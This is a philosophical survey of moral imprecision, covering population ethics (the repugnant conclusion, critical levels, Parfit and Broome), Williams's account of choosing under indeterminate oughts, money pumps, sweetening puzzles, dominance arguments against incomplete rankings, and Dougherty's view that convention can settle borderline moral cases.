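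The problem arises without this formula too. In *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Rabinowicz (2009) illustrates Broome's argument with a family in three possible worlds. In the first, Adam has a welfare of 3 and Eve has 4. In the second, Adam and Eve each have 3, and a third person, Cain, also has 3. Eve is worse off and Cain's existence is neutral, so the second world should be worse than the first. In the third, Adam has 3, Eve has 4 and Cain has 1. This world is worse than the second, because Cain loses more than Eve gains and there is more inequality. So if the first world were better than the second, it would also be better than the third. But the third world is the first with Cain added at a welfare of 1. If adding him at that level is also neutral, the first world cannot be better than the third, and therefore cannot be better than the second.

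Broome expects global warming to kill tens of millions of people over the centuries. He also expects it to change how many people ever live, though he doesn't try to predict whether that number will rise or fall. He thinks that change will almost certainly be larger than the number killed. If the value of the change is as imprecise as the value of the billion lives in the example, it may be indeterminate whether global warming is bad at all.

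Rabinowicz defends the intuition and does not think greediness is a decisive objection to it. His defence has some merit, because the value of the billion lives is unsettled over a range of 20 billion, and we should expect it to make smaller effects unsettled as well. The word "neutral" makes this sound stranger than it is, since it suggests a value of zero, and adding zero could not make a loss unsettled. But the intuition was useful because it let an economist ignore the survivors' descendants when she valued a safer road, and on this defence she no longer could.

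The range also needs an explanation. In standard examples of incommensurability, such as Sartre's student who must choose between his mother and the French Resistance, two different values conflict. Broome objects that no such conflict seems to arise when the only difference is one more person with a decent life. Gustaf Arrhenius, in his chapter for Andersson and Herlitz, raises a similar objection to Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, who count only welfare.

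Arrhenius also shows how much their range leaves unranked. With critical levels from 0 to 20, it would be indeterminate whether a million people in torment, at −100, are a better population than ten million people at 5, whose lives are worth living. At a critical level of 0, the values are −100 million and +50 million. At 20, they are −120 million and −150 million, so the tormented population ranks higher. Almost everyone would judge the other population better, which seems a strong reason to think that 20 is too high for the top of the range, even if we are unsure where the top should be.

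### Can imprecision block the repugnant conclusion?

A range of critical levels prevents the repugnant conclusion only by leaving some populations unranked. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 20. A thousand people at welfare level 100 have a value of 100,000 if the critical level is 0 and 80,000 if it is 20. A million people at welfare level 2 have a value of 2 million if the critical level is 0 and minus 18 million if it is 20. The larger population is therefore neither determinately better nor determinately worse.

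Parfit held that many excellent lives are better than any number of lives that are much less good, even though each extra life worth living makes the world better by an amount that never shrinks. The obvious objection is that small steps lead from excellent lives to poor ones. A thousand people with a quality of life of 100 seem less good than a much larger population at 99, which seems less good than a still larger one at 98, and so on down to lives barely worth living.

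Parfit answered that the larger population at each step is at most "imprecisely equally good", meaning that neither population is better but the two are not exactly equal. He insisted that this imprecision is in the facts about value, not in our words or knowledge. The minister's plans show how it could help. B is not determinately worse than A+, and A is not determinately worse than B, but A is determinately worse than A+, so two steps that are not determinately worse can add up to one that is. Similarly, Parfit allowed that enough of the best lives of people who stopped developing at 12 might be no worse than the best lives of adults, that enough lives that stopped at 11 might be no worse than those, and so on down to infancy. He could still hold that adult lives are better than any number of infant ones.

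Parfit needs at least two unranked steps, as Eckersley proved for cycles of this kind. The lack of ranking must also persist however many people we add. Otherwise we could repair the argument by making the larger population larger still. Henrik Andersson uses indeterminacy in his own answer to a similar argument about pain. He accepts that the indeterminacy must be "radical" in this sense, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

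Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, argues that imprecision is irrelevant because Parfit's argument was never valid. Parfit's premise is that for any population we can find a better one that is much larger and has slightly lower welfare. It doesn't follow that repeating this will bring us down to lives barely worth living, because the drops in welfare may get smaller and smaller. A formula illustrates the point. Suppose the value of *n* people who each have welfare *w* is exactly

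*w* × *n* / (*n* + 1,000)

A thousand people at 100 then have a value of 50. To do better with lower welfare, we need the following numbers:

| Welfare of each person | People needed to beat 1,000 people at 100 |
|---|---|
| 75 | More than 2,000 |
| 60 | More than 5,000 |
| 51 | More than 50,000 |
| 50 or less | No number is enough |

This ranking is complete and precise, and it satisfies Parfit's premise, since adding people can always compensate for a small enough drop in welfare. But no chain of improvements starting from the thousand people gets down to 50. Parfit would dislike the formula because each extra life adds less value than the one before. Broome replies that his own argument needs only an ordering of populations, and that one could assign numbers to such an ordering so that each extra person adds the same value.

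The conclusion does follow from a stronger premise, that a fixed, finite series of drops leads from excellent lives to barely good ones, and that extra people can outweigh each drop. Many philosophers find this premise attractive too, but Broome thinks they are confusing it with the weaker one. He compares the mistake to one of Zeno's paradoxes. An arrow in flight always has some small distance left to cover, but no particular small distance always remains, so the arrow does reach its target.

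Broome is right that we can consistently reject the repugnant conclusion without any imprecision. But a precise ranking has an implausible consequence that he plays down. With this formula, if a population at 51 is better than the original thousand people, no number of people at 50 could be better than that population. Most people find it hard to believe that a drop of one point could matter so much. The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks vagueness makes this easier to accept, since there need be no particular step at which adding people definitely stops helping. Broome answers that it was not a problem in the first place. Chang, in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, claims that only parity lets us keep believing that a large gain in numbers can compensate for a small loss of quality. Presumably it compensates by making the larger population on a par with the smaller one, not better.

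The mere addition argument is still hard to reject after allowing for imprecision and Broome's point about shrinking drops, because there are reasons to accept each step. In one of Parfit's versions, we start with a thousand people at a welfare level of 100. We raise them to 101 and add a billion people at 95. Then we bring everybody to 99. Parfit accepts that the first change is an improvement, so he has to deny that the second one is, although a billion people gain 4 units each and only a thousand lose 2. He admits that this is implausible, and defends it only as less implausible than the repugnant conclusion. That gives no reason to agree to someone who is more confident that the second change is an improvement than that the repugnant conclusion is false.

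### When a difference survives

One outcome is determinately better than another if and only if it comes out ahead on every permissible precisification, using the same one for both. There are three common ways for this to happen:

- It is better in one respect and at least as good in every other, as A+ is compared with A.
- It is worse in some respect, but its advantages outweigh this even at the least favourable permissible weights. In the minister's model, that means gaining more than 1.5 units of one value for each unit of the other.
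- The outcomes contain different numbers of people, but the effect on those who exist in both is greater than anything the change in numbers could be worth in the opposite direction. If a billion existing people lost 30 units each, adding a billion people at 10 could make up for at most a third of the loss, so the package would be determinately worse.

In the first of these conditions, "at least as good" can't be replaced by "not worse". Brian Hedden points out that many well-known philosophers have made this substitution, and that it produces cycles in which each outcome is better than the next. Suppose two sisters could each be a writer or a doctor. Neither career is better than the other, even if one sister would be slightly more successful in one of them.

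| Outcome | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More successful writer | Less successful doctor |
| 2 | Less successful writer | More successful writer |
| 3 | More successful doctor | Less successful writer |
| 4 | Less successful doctor | More successful doctor |

Outcome 1 is better than outcome 2 for Ann and not worse for Beth. Outcome 2 is better than 3 for Beth and not worse for Ann, and 3 is better than 4 for Ann and not worse for Beth. But 4 is better than 1 for Beth and not worse for Ann. If being better for one sister and not worse for the other were enough to make an outcome better overall, each outcome would be better than the next and the last would be better than the first.

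The three conditions also differ in how much they depend on the edges of the permissible range, which are usually vague themselves. If plan A had a welfare score of 12.1, it would beat B at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 but lose at 0.39, and the minister may not be sure that 0.39 is too low. She has no such worry about A+ and A, because A+ is better at any weight that gives welfare some importance.

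## How should one choose when it is indeterminate what is right?

The health minister can reject plan A, because A+ is determinately better, but she still has to choose between A+ and B, and it is indeterminate which of those is better. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, shows how this difficulty differs from ignorance with a story about a man who may have promised, at a party, to vote for Mary as party president. He has since learned that Fred's policies are much better. In the first version of the story, he can't remember whether he promised. In the second, he remembers every word, but the words were ambiguous, and he was neither clearly sober enough to make a promise nor clearly too drunk to. He could ask the other guests what happened in the first version, but in the second there is nothing left for him to find out.

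### Why not take an average?

Someone who lacks a fact can weight the possibilities by how likely they are. If the forgetful voter thinks there is a 10% chance that he promised, he can weigh a small risk of breaking his word against the certainty of helping a worse candidate. Some philosophers treat doubts about moral theory the same way. They rank acts by their average value across the theories, giving more weight to the likelier theories.

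Suppose the minister tries this and gives equal probability to weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Plan A then averages 6.0 and plan B 5.5, the same as their values at a weight of 0.5. In her model, averaging over any set of weights gives the same result as using the average weight, so she would still be choosing an exact weight, which she could not justify. If there were a correct weight, she might have evidence that some weights were more likely to be correct than others, but on the view we are considering there isn't one.

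Averaging also makes her choice too sensitive to small changes in welfare. A and B are equal only if the average weight is exactly 6/13, and the extra half unit of welfare in A+ would then oblige her to choose A+. But she finds it just as hard to compare A+ with B as to compare A with B. Williams draws a similar objection from Chang, with the example of someone torn between giving to a charity for the homeless and giving to an arts charity, who would still be torn if one of them were to get an extra penny.

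### Williams's three kinds of theory

Some theories treat indeterminacy as a special source of ignorance, so that what we say about the forgetful voter also applies to the one who remembers everything. The best known is the epistemic theory of vagueness. Like Schoenfield, Williams thinks it fails for moral words, because they seem to keep their reference when usage shifts. He prefers a theory he developed with Elizabeth Barnes, on which the world itself is unsettled. Barnes and Ross Cameron have applied it to the future. It may be unsettled today whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow, yet people can sensibly be uncertain and hope that the trains will run. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because whether the man promised will never be settled, unlike whether the trains run.

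This approach also needs an account of what kind of uncertainty the voter has. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if he keeps a promise and 0 if he doesn't, and whether he keeps it is borderline. If he is uncertain about a fact, the outcome might have an average value of 0.5, and he should prefer a sure 0.8. If he is uncertain about morality, Williams would not take an average, because he thinks that what people should do depends on the correct values and not on their guesses about them. The outcome is then worth either 1 or 0, and the voter can't tell whether to prefer it to the sure 0.8.

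Other theories change the ordinary rules of truth, so that a borderline claim might be neither true nor false, or both, or true to some degree. Williams illustrates these options with a bower bird that wants as many blue things as possible. It can peck right and create one blue thing, or peck left and create two things that are borderline blue. Suppose a thing counts only if it is *true* that it is blue. If borderline claims are neither true nor false, pecking left adds nothing, so the bird should peck right. If they are both true and false, pecking left adds two. If each thing is blue to degree 0.6, pecking left adds 1.2, but at degree 0.4 it would add only 0.8. Each theory therefore gives the bird a clear answer, but none gives the minister one, because both of her scores are exact and only their relative weight is unsettled.

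These theories do less well when the borderline claim is about what someone ought to do. Suppose a woman has promised the bird something blue, and has only a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. If borderline claims are neither true nor false, or both true and false, the most workable rule lets her bring either, though surely she should bring the spoon. If truth comes in degrees, she may do whatever is permissible to the highest degree. This gives the right answer, and Williams considers the degree theory the best of its kind. But he notes that the corresponding rule for cases of ignorance, to do whatever is most likely to be permissible, is known to fail. Suppose a doctor has one drug that is sure to help her patient a little and two others, one that would cure him and one that would kill him, but she doesn't know which is which. She should prescribe the mild drug, even though it is certainly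 not the best one.

Williams's own theory keeps ordinary logic. Exactly one way of making "promise" precise is correct, but it is indeterminate which. The voter may do anything that is not determinately wrong, and he has to make up his mind. He judges that his words were a promise, or that they were not, and resolves to treat similar words the same way from then on, so his choice is more than picking one of two identical tins of soup. A bystander who takes no side on whether he promised can't blame him for his vote, because blaming him would mean taking a side. The voter also knows that he could just as easily have decided the other way, which Williams thinks explains why such decisions are so uncomfortable. The rule permitting anything not determinately wrong would, by itself, let the woman bring the fork, but Williams adds that a moral person will bring the spoon, since only bringing the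 spoon is a reliable way of keeping the promise.

### Trading down

Under a simple rule, the minister may choose any option unless another is determinately better. This rule excludes A and C but allows A+ and B. It is slightly more lenient than Williams's rule. Suppose we add a compromise, plan D, which scores 5.5 for both welfare and fairness and is therefore worth 5.5 at every weight. D is better than A+ at a weight of 0.4, where A+ is worth 5.4, and better than B at 0.6, where B is worth 5.0. So neither is determinately better than D, and the simple rule permits it. But at every permissible weight, either A+ or B is better than D. If the right plan is the best one, choosing D is determinately wrong, and Williams's rule forbids it. The stricter rule seems preferable here. The doctor's mild drug protected her patient from her ignorance, but D offers no such protection because there is no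 correct weight that the minister might have missed.

Both rules allow a bad series of trades. Suppose the minister has adopted A+. She may swap it for B, because A+ is not determinately better than B. Later she may swap B for A, because B is not determinately better than A. She has then lost half a unit of welfare with no gain in return. If her advisers kept offering her slightly worse versions of both plans, she could keep trading down.

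Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses trades to argue that a rational person's preferences must rank every pair of options. In the classic money pump, a man prefers C to A, B to C and A to B. Starting with A, he trades it for C, then C for B, then pays a little to trade B for A, so he ends up with A and less money. He prefers to make each trade, whereas the minister can stop at A+ or at B without going against any of her preferences. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, accept that the case against incomplete preferences needs more assumptions than the case against circular ones. One might assume, for example, that a rational person avoids any situation in which she could permissibly make herself worse off and could not gain. A critic can answer that she need not avoid the situation, as long as she makes the harmless choice once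 she is in it.

If the minister foresees both offers, she can apply her rule to whole plans of action. Swapping twice gives her A and never swapping gives her A+, so swapping twice is determinately worse and her rule forbids planning it. This doesn't help if she doesn't foresee the second offer. She could then follow a rule about past choices, such as never accepting anything determinately worse than an option she has turned down. That prevents the loss, but it makes what she is permitted to do depend on her history. A new minister who inherits plan B may swap it for A, but her predecessor, choosing between the same two plans, may not.

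Making up her mind in Williams's sense would also protect her. Any weight at which B beats A+ also makes B beat A, so if she chooses B and resolves to act on such a weight from then on, she will refuse to swap B for A. She thereby commits to one of several defensible views, much as Gloor's marathon runner commits to one kind of fitness. The drawback is that a groundless decision about hospitals may govern many later decisions. Bradley also argues in *Pick the sugar*, using a choice between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari, that people can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. The trades seem to establish that the minister needs some policy for sequences of choices, but not that she must rank A+ against B.

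### Hare's opaque sweetening

Incomplete rankings cause a different problem when there is risk. Suppose a woman has no preference between being a lawyer and being a poet, and an extra dollar for either would not give her one. A coin toss will decide her career, and she has to choose between two bets:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bet | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened bet | Poet, with $1 extra | Lawyer, with $1 extra |

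This is Francis and Gustafsson's version of a puzzle from Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). The sweetened bet offers the same chance of each career with a dollar added, so it seems she ought to take it. But she knows in advance that if the coin lands heads, she won't prefer being a poet with an extra dollar to being a lawyer, and if it lands tails, she won't prefer being a lawyer with an extra dollar to being a poet. Schoenfield and several other philosophers conclude that she may take either bet.

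Hare thinks the agent should take the sweetened bet, and Francis and Gustafsson agree. They point out that we can't always adopt in advance the attitudes we know we will have later. For example, someone choosing between an extra dollar if a coin lands heads and an extra dollar if it lands tails should be indifferent now, even though she knows she won't be after the toss.

They also argue directly that it should not matter which side of the coin brings which career. The argument uses an apple and an orange, which a person may be unable to rank, and poison, which is worse than both. Consider four bets on three equally likely events:

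| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Bet 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Bet 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Bet 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each bet differs from the one before only in that the poison and one fruit have swapped places. Either fruit is easy to compare with poison, so it should not matter which of two equally likely events brings the poison and which brings the fruit. All four bets are therefore equally good. The first and last differ only in which event brings which fruit, so that can't matter either. By the same reasoning, the plain bet is as good as one that makes the woman a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails. The sweetened bet gives the same results as that second bet, plus a dollar, whichever way the coin lands.

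This is a strong argument, though it assumes that we can ignore any event in which two bets have the same result. We have to give up some attractive principle in any case. Ryan Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents an impossibility result, according to which no decision theory for people with such preferences can meet all of a handful of independently plausible constraints.

### The dominance argument

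Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use lotteries in *Share the Sugar* to argue that there are no incomplete rankings. In their case, two people, say the sisters Ann and Beth, could each be a writer or a doctor. We suppose that neither career is better and that the two are not equally good.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann a writer, Beth a doctor | Ann a doctor, Beth a writer |
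| Lottery 2 | Ann a slightly more successful writer, Beth a writer | Both doctors |

The argument has two main premises:

- *Personal Good.* Suppose everyone is equally likely to exist in either lottery. If one lottery gives each person at least as good a chance of reaching any given quality of life, and gives somebody a better chance, it is the better lottery.
- *Negative Dominance.* One lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is at least as good as one of the other's.

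In both lotteries each sister has an even chance of either career, but Ann would be a more successful writer in Lottery 2. Personal Good therefore implies that Lottery 2 is better. But if the careers are unranked, neither outcome of Lottery 2 is at least as good as either outcome of Lottery 1, so Negative Dominance implies that Lottery 2 is not better. Anyone who accepts both principles has to deny that the careers are unranked.

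The argument also assumes that two outcomes are unranked if they differ only in which of two unranked lives one person has, and that unranked outcomes can stay unranked after a small enough change to one person's life. People who think rankings can be incomplete already accept something close to this.

Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument to whole populations. If the premises hold, they rule out a range of critical levels for adding people, as well as most imprecise trade-offs between total welfare and equality. With some further assumptions, if the ranking of outcomes is complete, so is the ranking of all lotteries that have finitely many outcomes with rational probabilities.

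Some people may reject Personal Good because, like the egalitarian critics of Harsanyi's third assumption, they care about whether a coin toss leaves people equal as well as about each person's chances. But this concern is unrelated to incomplete rankings, and Tarsney and colleagues could arrange their example so that the lottery Personal Good favours leaves people at least as equal as the other does.

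They think defenders of incomplete rankings would do better to give up Negative Dominance, especially if they regard the gaps as a kind of vagueness. On any permissible way of making "better" precise, either being a writer is at least as good as being a doctor, or being a doctor is better. If being a writer is at least as good, then making both sisters writers, with Ann slightly more successful, is better than either outcome of Lottery 1. If being a doctor is better, then making both sisters doctors is better than either outcome of Lottery 1. So Lottery 2 determinately contains an outcome better than anything in Lottery 1, but it is indeterminate which outcome that is. Plan D was similar, since at each weight some other plan beat it, but no single plan beat it at every weight.

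Francis and Gustafsson offer a more ordinary counterexample. An employer offers $160,000 a year with 35 days' holiday, or a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, less of both than the sure package. Someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amount may therefore prefer the sure package to the coin toss, even if she doesn't prefer it to either package the toss could give her. Negative Dominance rules this out. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Lederman shows that Negative Dominance also conflicts, under natural assumptions, with Independence, a standard axiom that says mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change which is better.

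Personal Good and Negative Dominance conflict even with a complete ranking if there is no limit on how many people may exist. Suppose the first generation is one person, each later generation is twice as large as the one before, and each has a one-in-three chance of being the last. Everyone in the last generation has a welfare of −1, and everyone earlier has +1. The last generation always outnumbers the earlier ones combined by one, so total welfare is certain to be −1. Yet anyone who is born has a two-in-three chance of a good life. Swapping the good and bad lives makes the total certain to be +1, but gives each person only a one-in-three chance of a good life. According to Personal Good, the first lottery is better, but a utilitarian who accepts Negative Dominance can't agree.

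At least one premise therefore has exceptions, so the argument is less threatening to someone who treats incompleteness as vagueness. It is more awkward for those who think the would-be lawyer may take the plain bet, because the principle they rely on implies Negative Dominance.

### When does a stipulated line bind?

People can sometimes remove indeterminacy instead of choosing despite it. Dougherty (2016), in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, imagines a neighbourhood with no custom about noisy parties. Noise at 8 pm is permissible, noise at 3 am is not, and 11.30 pm is a borderline case. A host whose party goes on until 11.30 doesn't know whether to feel guilty, and her neighbours waver between tolerating the noise and resenting it. She could pick a finishing time arbitrarily, but she and her neighbours might suspect that she had picked one that suited her.

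Suppose all the residents agree that parties may be noisy until midnight but no later. Dougherty argues that this cutoff binds them because people have the power to give up claims against each other and to take on duties. The residents give up any complaint about noise at 11.30 and commit themselves to silence after midnight, although 11.45 might have served just as well. They can also do this tacitly, without a meeting, if a few hosts happen to stop at midnight, others copy them, and everyone comes to accept the practice and knows that everyone else does. But if the residents only put up with the noise grudgingly, it remains indeterminate whether the noise is permissible.

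This power has limits. People who have learned to defer to a privileged group do not lose their claims against it by accepting the custom. A majority can't give up a minority's claims, although the minority may agree to settle such matters by majority vote. Their silence can count as consent if it would have been easy to object. Dougherty also thinks that people can make a borderline act permissible only when the indeterminacy comes from their own claims. In his example, a fetus is a borderline case of a person. A community could commit itself to a stricter line on abortion, but he thinks the loss of women's freedom would matter more than removing the indeterminacy. It could also agree not to punish abortions in the borderline period, but it could not make them determinately permissible.

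A legislature can draw the line at an exact day, and courts can set binding precedents, but Dougherty thinks nobody has similar authority over morality. A doctor who obeys the law is safe from prosecution but may still have no answer about whether she acts wrongly. By contrast, Henry Richardson thinks the moral community's further efforts can help determine which actions are right when valid moral norms leave it indeterminate what to do, according to Cruft's *Moral powers and the moral community* (2023).

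On Dougherty's account, a parliament could probably bind the minister to a weight of 0.5, if the citizens accept its authority over health spending and the result is not unjust. She would then have to choose A+, even though a weight of 0.42, which favours B, was just as defensible. But a parliament could not settle by vote that killing one person is permissible if it saves 1,000, because that person has a claim that other people's votes do not remove.
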